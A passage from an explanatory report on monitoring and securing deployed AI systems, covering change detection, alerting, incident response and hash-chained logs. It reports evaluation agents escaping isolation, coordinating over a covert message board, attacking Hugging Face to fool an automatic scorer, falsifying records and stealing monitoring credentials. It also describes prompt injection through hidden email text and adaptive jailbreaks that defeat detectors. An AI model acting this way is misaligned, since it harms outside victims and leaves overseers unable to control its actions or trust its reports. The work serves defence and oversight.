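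The third change, released on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

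Although the 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 faults were in the product, complaints looked random in both cases because the changes overlapped and each affected different users. Both times, the evaluations at first missed problems that users had noticed. Pinning a model name would not have prevented any of the six faults, and a company that only compared version names would not have detected them.

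Users of Claude Code had some evidence of their own. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading first towards editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms she found are consistent with it. InfoQ also describes a complaint that Claude Code hands some tasks to a smaller model more often than users expect, and that this is visible only in the most detailed logging setting. Because one task may involve several models, an agent's trace should record the model used for every step.

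Another user claimed that the word limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. If every release came with a published hash of its system prompt, users who could read the running prompt could check such a claim themselves.

Both postmortems are about quality, and neither reports that a safeguard failed or an attacker gained anything. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code from Claude Code, but a warning does not show how many vulnerabilities the code contained.

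Still, a safety filter is often a model on a server, with its own routing, settings and compiler, so the same kinds of fault could affect it. If a routing error let 0.8% of requests skip the filter, an attacker who sent the same harmful request in 100 separate conversations would have a 55% chance of getting past it at least once. With sticky routing, the attacker could then stay on the unprotected server.

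Users would also be much less likely to report such a fault. Anthropic learned of both incidents largely from customer complaints, but an attacker whose request gets through has no reason to complain. A deployer can't rely on user reports to learn that a filter has stopped working, so it has to keep testing the filter.

### Tests for unannounced changes

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers can still test whether the model behind an API has changed. Model equality testing, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, compares answers from two dates, or from a hosted model and a trusted copy. The insurer could use it like this:

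1. Choose 25 prompts from its own work and save about 10 answers to each. These are the reference.
2. Later, collect the same number of answers from the same API with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for pairs within the old set, pairs within the new set, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the average match within the old set to the average match within the new set, and subtract twice the average match between the sets. The result is close to zero if nothing has changed.
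5. Shuffle all the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the model has changed.

In simulations with an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). It detected the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, much less often. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

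A failed test means that the provider was serving something other than the published model, so a safeguard test on the published weights may not apply. The served model isn't necessarily worse. On programming questions, the size of the difference between the two models was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy.

Later tests are far cheaper because they need only one token of output. Some APIs return log probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to produce each possible token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", record the log probabilities for the first token of the reply, and repeat this several times. The values vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages from two periods. Like model equality testing, it shuffles the samples to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

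Most APIs don't return log probabilities. For those, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts to which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so the software should always pick the most probable token. When two tokens are tied, however, rounding noise makes the answer switch between them. Even a tiny change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears, whereas a small change wouldn't alter the answer to a prompt with one clear favourite.

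One such prompt isn't enough, because if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. With five prompts, the chance of this happening for all of them is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers chose five prompts with three requests each.

The next table compares the methods on small artificial changes to open-weight models. The score is the chance that a test measures a larger difference for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

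| Test | What the API must return | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied tokens | Text, at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The tied-token figures come from a later and larger set of models, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Largely the same team developed the two cheap methods and the benchmark. In the later study, model equality testing did much better at temperature zero, scoring 0.88 for $67 a year.

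Both cheap tests have found apparent changes in commercial services. Using log probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They asked four providers about earlier findings, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The tied-token test found 8 lasting changes among 53 hosted models in 23 days, including Together AI's redirect.

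### How the tests fail

All of these tests work best when every request reaches the changed model. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent 20% of requests to a quantized model, model equality testing detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms when there was no substitution. Model equality testing would probably have missed Anthropic's misrouting, even in the hour when the largest share of requests was misrouted.

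A dishonest provider can also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Repeated requests containing only "x" would be easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns and reports that the test could detect quantization, harmful fine-tuning and added jailbreak prompts. But the test compares the API with a genuine copy that the customer runs, so it can't check a closed model.

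Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In trials by Cai and colleagues, models could usually name their family but not their size or whether they were quantized, and a provider could make them give a false name with one line in the system prompt.

A bigger security problem is that some dangerous changes barely affect ordinary answers. A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger might leave the reply to "x" almost the same, particularly if the attacker used a light form of fine-tuning such as LoRA, which adds a small set of new numbers instead of adjusting all the weights. All the methods in the 2025 comparison had difficulty detecting LoRA, and none would detect a changed filter threshold unless the test prompts came close to triggering the filter.

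The insurer should therefore run a low-cost statistical test every hour and send a small set of known attacks through the complete deployment every day. The hourly test can detect that something about the model has changed, but not what. The daily attacks test the filter and the refund limits directly. If either result changes, staff can repeat the full test with 400 chats.

Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce signed proof of which model file and software they loaded. A customer could then check the hash of a hosted model instead of relying on the provider's statement. Cai and colleagues found that, with 64 requests running at once, using the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token of each reply took about 16% longer to arrive. But the provider has to offer the service, and the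 proof wouldn't cover a filter running outside the sealed area.

### The change record and the way back

Suppose the insurer wants shorter answers from its chat agent. Its change record, again invented, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | System prompt 12 replaced by 13; adds "Keep answers under 80 words" |
| Identifiers | Hashes of both prompts; full text in the registry |
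| Unchanged | Hosted model, version of 3 August 2026; medium reasoning; tools; filter threshold |
| Reason and requester | Customers find answers too long; head of customer service |
| Reviewer | Security engineer who did not write the change |
| Tests | Same 400 chats as on 20 August: 9 attempted wrongful refunds (6 before), 3 went through (2 before) |
| Rollout | 5% of new conversations from 09:00 UTC on 12 October; all of them from 19 October |
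| Signals to watch | Refunds per hour, refunds stopped by the limits, filter verdicts, complaints |
| Rollback | Payments engineer on duty restores prompt 12 if refunds exceed twice the usual rate |
| Outcome | Staff complete this after the rollout |

The record should list what stayed the same, because two teams may each change something on the same day and assume the rest of the system is constant. The start time should be exact and include the time zone, so staff can compare it with the logs. The insurer should also record changes made by the provider, even if it can write only "statistical test shifted at 14:00 UTC; cause unknown".

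The difference between six attempted refunds with the old prompt and nine with the new one may be chance. If the true rates were 1.5% and 2.25%, the insurer would need about 5,000 chats with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could reasonably adopt the new prompt without a test that large, because the payments service still blocks any unapproved refund above ₹2,000. If that limit existed only in the prompt, the insurer would be wise to run the larger test first.

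A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make Claude less capable. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Each stage of a rollout has to include enough conversations for a fault to appear. If 5% of the insurer's traffic is 40 conversations a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of them has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in a week.

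Restoring an earlier version is simple for a prompt that the insurer keeps in its own registry, but it can be impossible for a hosted model that the provider has retired. The rollback plan should name a second model that the insurer has already tested, or a reduced service to switch to, such as answering questions without the refund tool. Turning off one tool is often faster and safer than restoring an old version, which may bring back a weakness that the newer one fixed.

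Restoring one part can also create a combination that nobody has tested. If the insurer adopted a new model after introducing prompt 13, going back to prompt 12 creates a new configuration, even though prompt 12 and the new model each worked before. The insurer should store complete sets of versions that have passed its tests together, and restore a whole set where it can. Staff should practise restoring a set, since an expired key or a deleted index could otherwise delay them during an incident.

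A rollback affects only future requests. It doesn't reverse refunds that the faulty version issued, and anything that version saved to memory or the answer cache may keep influencing the restored version. If every log entry includes the prompt and model version, staff can find each conversation the faulty version handled, correct the refunds and remove what it saved.

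## Collecting threat data and turning it into alerts

Staff can roll back a faulty version only after someone notices the fault. Nobody can read all the logs of a busy deployment, so staff need a way to choose which events to check. Threat data is what an organisation knows about how attackers operate. An alert is a message that software sends to a person when a logged event matches this data.

### What a threat record contains

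A threat record describes one way of attacking a system. This invented example covers the email that made the invoicing agent send out the supplier accounts file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Prompt injection through hidden text in an incoming email |
| Target component | The invoicing agent's email reader; the damage happens through its send-email tool |
| Pattern | A request for a file "for verification", with an address outside the company |
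| Affected versions | Works on the hosted model of 3 August 2026 with system prompt 7; other versions not tested |
| Evidence | Trace T-81 and email M-552; the attack succeeded in 14 of 50 repeat tests |
| Confidence | High that the email caused the transfer; low that the supplier's own staff wrote it |
| Logs that would reveal it | The text of each email, and the recipient of each message the agent sends |
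| Countermeasure | The send-email tool refuses to send attachments to addresses outside the supplier list |

Each claim has its own confidence level because the trace is good evidence of what caused the transfer but not of who wrote the email. The versions field should distinguish "not tested" from "tested and not affected", or readers may assume newer versions are safe.

The pattern is the hardest field to write well. It has to be general enough to catch reworded versions of this email without flagging every ordinary request for a file. Describing something the attacker needs usually helps, which in this case is an outside address to receive the file.

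Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories of threat, from prompt injection to model theft, and propose logging the data that would reveal each route of attack. For example, a poisoned document may keep appearing in search results for unrelated questions. Text broken up with hidden characters produces unusually many tokens for its length. A tool that should return "yes" or "no" may return a paragraph of instructions. All of these also happen innocently, so they justify a closer look but don't prove an attack. A deployer can still use such a list to find data it has forgotten to log.

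### Where threat data comes from

No single source covers all the threats to a deployment.

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Common names for techniques, with case studies | How often attackers use each technique, and whether it works on a particular deployment |
| AI incident databases | Accounts of failures and harm, mostly from news reports | Incidents that nobody noticed or made public, and often the technical details |
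| Vulnerability identifiers (CVE numbers) | A number for one flaw in one product, usually with the affected versions | Weaknesses that most models share, such as prompt injection, and many flaws in hosted services |
| Providers' misuse reports | Real attackers, described by a company that can see many customers' traffic | Misuse that the provider failed to detect or chose not to publish |
| Red-team tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission | Labelled attacks on the deployer's own system | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
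| The organisation's own logs | Real traffic with its full context | Attacks that haven't reached the organisation yet, and those it didn't recognise |

The insurer could start with the ATLAS techniques that apply to its chat agent, ask a red team to try each one, and save the results as labelled examples. It would then have attacks to learn from even if its own logs contain none.

CVE numbers are the most precise of these sources because staff can compare the affected versions with their inventory. But someone still has to make the comparison and install the fix. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's own machines through an operating system flaw that already had a public CVE number. OpenAI could have found the flaw without new research, although even a well-run company can take days to fix a newly published one.

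Many incidents never reach a public database. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

### Why companies share little

A company that shares a threat record takes most of the risk, while other companies get most of the benefit. The record may reveal customers' data, trade secrets or an unfixed weakness. It can also help attackers or become evidence in court. OpenAI received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in the same week that it published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

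Publishing the details of an attack can greatly help others. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a detailed timeline of the attack on its systems. Elastic, which sells security software, then matched each stage to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic has an interest in presenting its rules as useful, and matching rules to a known attack is much easier than catching an unknown one. But without the detailed timeline, customers could not have compared the rules with the attack.

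Companies can reduce the risk of sharing threat data by sharing less of each record. The invoicing company could give other firms the outside address, the hash of the email and a description of the pattern without revealing any supplier's bank details. The address and the hash will soon be useless, because an attacker can change both in minutes. The pattern will stay useful longer, but turning it into a detector takes more work.

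### From labelled attacks to a detector

A detector can be a rule or a classifier. A rule is a condition that someone writes by hand, such as "alert when the agent sends a file to an address that first appeared in a document it fetched for the same task". Staff can read a rule and see why it fired. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new input a score. Building one takes roughly four steps:

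1. Collect attacks from logs, red-team tests and outside sources, along with a much larger number of ordinary prompts.
2. Have people label each example, and record disagreements instead of hiding them.
3. Train the classifier on some of the examples and test it on the rest.
4. Choose a threshold, which is the score above which the software raises an alert.

If ten rewrites of the same attack are split between a classifier's training and test sets, the classifier can pass the test by recognising attacks that closely resemble ones it was trained on. A better test uses whole families of attacks that were kept out of training, or attacks more recent than any in the training set.

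Detection can become less effective when attacks change. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences by giving them one example of each of a few jailbreak strategies and having a language model write many similar ones. The best defence trained a classifier on these examples. It cut the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks like the examples, but only more than 15-fold for a set that differed from them. If 60% of attempts had succeeded beforehand, fewer than 0.25% of the similar jailbreaks and fewer than 4% of the different ones would still succeed. The second result is still good, but an attacker with a few dozen tries could get through.

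Those jailbreaks had not been adjusted to beat the classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, repeatedly adjusting each attack according to how the defence responded. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates close to zero.

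A detector's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of its performance in deployment. Rules about actions should hold up better than classifiers that read text, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly but still needs the agent to send the file. But the rule about new addresses would miss an attacker who takes over a supplier's real mailbox and has the file sent there.

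### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer's agent receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

- It flags 90 of the 100 attacks.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999.

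Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are real, or about one in 112. Staff would need about 840 hours to check them all at five minutes each. If the million prompts were a week's traffic, that would be full-time work for 21 people.

The share of alerts that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* is the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags. When attacks are rare, lowering *f* increases the share of real alerts far more than raising *r* does.

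| Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

In a test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, the first detector would raise 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, so its seller could truthfully say that 99% of its alerts are real. Buyers should instead ask for the false-alert rate on ordinary traffic, preferably their own.

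Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also lets more attacks through. Linking signals from different logs can work better. Suppose the software raises an alert only if the detector flags a prompt and the agent then does something unusual in the same trace, such as paying an account it has never paid before. If such an action follows 80% of the detected attacks and 0.5% of the false alarms, 72 true alerts and about 50 false ones remain. Staff then check 122 alerts instead of 10,089, and most are real. The rule drops 18 true alerts, but in those cases the agent didn't take the unusual action.

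The 0.5% has to be measured among the false alarms themselves, because the same innocent event may trigger both signals. For example, a new supplier's first email may trigger the detector and lead to a payment to a new account. If 10% of the false alarms came with an unusual action, about 1,000 false alerts would remain and only 7% of all alerts would be real.

Staff can also group prompts by account. Suppose the 100 attacks come from 5 accounts with 20 prompts each, and every other account also sends 20 prompts. An alert for any account with at least three flagged prompts would almost certainly catch all 5 attackers, along with about 50 of the 49,995 harmless accounts. This estimate assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across accounts, but in practice they cluster, since a customer who works in security may routinely write about attacks.

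Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the July attack to this kind of linking, in this case between several signals from the company's security systems, which it sorts with a language model. Detection was not quick. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers' first action was on 9 July and their last on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The attackers spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

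Hugging Face's staff tried to use hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A security team that plans to analyse attacks with AI should check in advance that the model's safeguards won't block the data.

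### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The agents used an internal service for storing software packages as a message board and a way to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board from 8 to 13 July and about 700 joined the attack.

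OpenAI says it had several chances to notice the problem. For each one, the useful question is whether the company lacked data, misread the data it had, or failed to escalate it to someone with the authority to act.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an early version of the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no incident response at this point, and it writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know of the board or grasp its significance. Staff had already seen the data, so the main failure seems to have been escalation. The team may also have taken the behaviour for another of the unintended shortcuts that agents in training often find.

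On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert was real and its technical explanation was correct, so OpenAI can't blame missing data. The staff misjudged what the facts meant, perhaps because agents are supposed to hack in a hacking test. They also seem to have had no rule requiring them to stop a run once agents left their assigned area.

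The agents' heavy use of the package service made it unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control. The agents had created administrator accounts nine days earlier, on 26 June, but this time OpenAI had no alert for a serious and fairly unusual event. Its staff took the service offline, replaced it, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These repairs were sensible, but the bigger problem was that agents were working together to get out. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day.

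OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from 8 to 18 July, although the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company was saving the agents' actions and written reasoning, but its software for checking models' reasoning had mostly covered internal coding work, not research runs like these. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

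At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left in an outside account. By then, each company had held half of the evidence for a week. Staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

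The 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach from Hugging Face or the police.

All of these signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed that month, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. But frequent false alarms would be a weaker excuse for 27 June than for the other dates, because by then the responders had already established what the agents were doing.

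### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders haven't tested this claim. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but their remit didn't include checking the claims in OpenAI's report or its planned repairs.

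The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, and a detector should do well on a case its designers have studied. The claim also lacks a false-alert rate. A monitor that alerted staff every hour would have caught the attack too, but staff might have ignored the alerts. A fairer test would let outsiders run the monitor on other incidents and on a large sample of ordinary runs.

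An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so OpenAI's new escalation rules may matter more than the monitor. The most severe alerts now go to responders at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to stop an evaluation when nobody answers an alert. Under these rules, staff who wanted the 27 June run to continue would have had to show that the alert was false.

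A rule like this is practical only for a detector with few false alerts. If the insurer paused its chat agent for each of 10,089 alerts, customers would rarely be able to use it. The insurer could reserve the rule for a few events that should never happen, such as a refund above the limit or a new permission that nobody approved. The on-call engineer would then switch off the refund tool before investigating. The engineer needs explicit authority to do this, because an engineer who has to wake a director for permission will be tempted to wait until morning.

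### The AISI incident and the one-hour response

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much faster response to agents that took unsanctioned action on the open internet. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

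The hour is counted from the alert, but the agents' actions began on 25 July, so some of them went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI admits that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. A human reviewer on the open-source project rejected the malicious code, and AISI credits human vigilance with preventing the worst outcomes in several cases.

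AISI was therefore quick to interpret and escalate but slow to detect. Goli treats the case as proof of the value of visibility, which is fair for the response but too favorable to the three days before it. The comparison with OpenAI also needs some care, because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week earlier and so given AISI's staff fresh reason to take a strange alert seriously. The agents also had different ways out, since AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and OpenAI had not. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that companies that treat these incidents as the same will choose the wrong fixes. AISI also reported the timings itself, although it plans an independent review by METR.

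### Duties to report incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and that the model that did most of the damage in the breach was an internal prototype. OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, so a regulator could perhaps argue that the duty covers that part. But a duty that begins at release will miss many incidents in testing, when providers often switch safeguards off.

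In the United States, officials have so far mostly demanded records after the event. Besides Alabama's subpoena, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. That protects evidence for a later case but doesn't warn anyone during an attack.

Where a law sets a deadline for reporting an incident, the time usually runs from when the organisation becomes aware of it. EU data-protection law, for example, requires organisations to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organisation that detects nothing has no deadline to meet, so these laws alone give organisations little incentive to monitor well.

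A direct warning is often more useful to the victim than a report to a regulator. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the link, whereas Services Australia heard about the access to its files 84 days after it happened. A deployer can require such warnings in its contract with a provider. For example, the insurer could require notice within 24 hours of any incident involving its data or credentials, with enough detail, such as account names and times, for it to search its own logs.

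### The dispute over publishing the agents' records

The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. He has since called for a law that would force companies to publish such traces, including what the engineers asked the agents to do.

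Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's technical account included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did give the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, on the condition that it could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

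The work of Wijk and colleagues is the best argument for letting outsiders read the records. OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers, and some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. A company that believes OpenAI's explanation will hide its answer keys better, which would do little to stop agents that can already produce the answers.

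Publishing the full traces has drawbacks, however. They contain working attacks, other companies' credentials and probably personal data, and removing these from tens of thousands of messages would be slow and error-prone. The unedited reasoning may also help competitors copy the models. Delangue has his own interest in publication, since his company was the victim and its business depends on people sharing AI work openly.

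Giving access only to chosen investigators avoids most of these problems, but it lets the company under investigation decide who gets access, which period they may study and how long they have. The review of the Hugging Face attack concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it excluded the May observations and most of the June events, when OpenAI could still have prevented the breach. It would be better for a regulator or another independent body to choose the investigators and set their remit. The investigators should have the power to see every record and a duty to keep dangerous details private.

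## Protecting logs against loss and alteration

An investigator with access to every record can still reach the wrong conclusion if the records are false or incomplete. A log can fail in four ways, which the table illustrates with the invoicing agent that emailed the supplier accounts file to an outside address.

| Failure | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The event never enters the log | The agent's software sends the email but writes no entry | A second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server |
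| The entry is false from the start | The entry names a supplier as the recipient | The same second record, with a field-by-field comparison |
| Someone edits the entry later | An intruder replaces the outside address the next day | A hash chain, with the latest hash stored elsewhere |
| The entry disappears | An intruder deletes it, or a disk fails | A hash chain to reveal the loss, and a copy on another system to repair it |

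A hash can reveal damage to a log but can't repair it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical storage migration that destroys an hour of a company's approval records. An email from that hour has no recorded approval, but the auditor can't conclude that nobody approved it.

To recover from such losses, a deployer needs a copy of the logs on another machine with different administrator credentials. The software should send each entry there immediately, because an intruder can delete any entry that exists only on the first machine. An agent's machine should hold no key that can change or delete the copy, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

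### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. The access-control system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also includes the entry's number:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entryₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. The software first writes the entry in a fixed format, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. This table shows five entries, with invented four-character hashes instead of the usual 64 characters.

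| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads email M-552 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads the accounts file | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Agent sends the file to an outside address | b204 | 59fa |
| 4 | Agent marks invoice 2207 as ready | 59fa | e3d8 |
| 5 | Agent writes its final answer | e3d8 | 10b6 |

If an intruder removes entry 3, the numbers jump from 2 to 4, and entry 4 lists the previous hash as 59fa although entry 2 has the hash b204. A program that checks the chain will report the break.

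The intruder can try to hide the break by renumbering entry 4 and changing its previous hash to b204. But this changes entry 4's own hash, perhaps to 41c7, while entry 5 still contains e3d8. The intruder then has to repair entry 5 too, which changes its hash from 10b6 to, say, 92ad. The log is then a consistent chain of four entries.

Anyone who controls the whole log can do this in moments. The only remaining evidence is outside the log, with someone who knows that it used to have five entries and end in 10b6. Signing the entries doesn't help if the intruder can also use the signing key.

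### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

An outside witness needs to store only two numbers, the count of entries and the latest hash. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging package that works this way. A witness run by the agent's vendor gives the vendor's customers no extra assurance. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, has an interest in this argument because he hopes to fund the package by selling a witness service, but the argument is correct. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that users still have to trust an operator that controls both the agent and the log.

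In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It also missed every fork, in which the operator keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each history is consistent on its own, so the checker has to compare it with a hash that the operator published earlier. With published hashes, the system detected all the attacks.

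The protection takes little time, storage or money. Recording an entry took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. The researchers published a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 entries, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. If the agent writes one entry a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries unnoticed. Publishing after every 10 entries would reduce that window to 10 seconds and raise the projected cost to about $23 per 100,000 entries.

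Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain is enough for internal audits if the log is on write-once storage, which lets software add data but not change it. Two companies that already agree on an auditor can send the hashes to that auditor. Most deployers don't need a blockchain, since a public one is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

### Merkle trees

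To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor needs every later entry too. That is a problem if the insurer wants to prove that it logged one customer's refund without revealing other customers' data. A Merkle tree solves it by combining the hashes in pairs. For eight entries:

1. The software hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
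3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one, called the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the root as a snapshot of all the records in the log. The operator signs the root, so two different signed roots for the same entries would be evidence of a fork.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry contributed to the root. To check entry 3, the auditor receives that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root the operator published earlier. If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the operator published the root.

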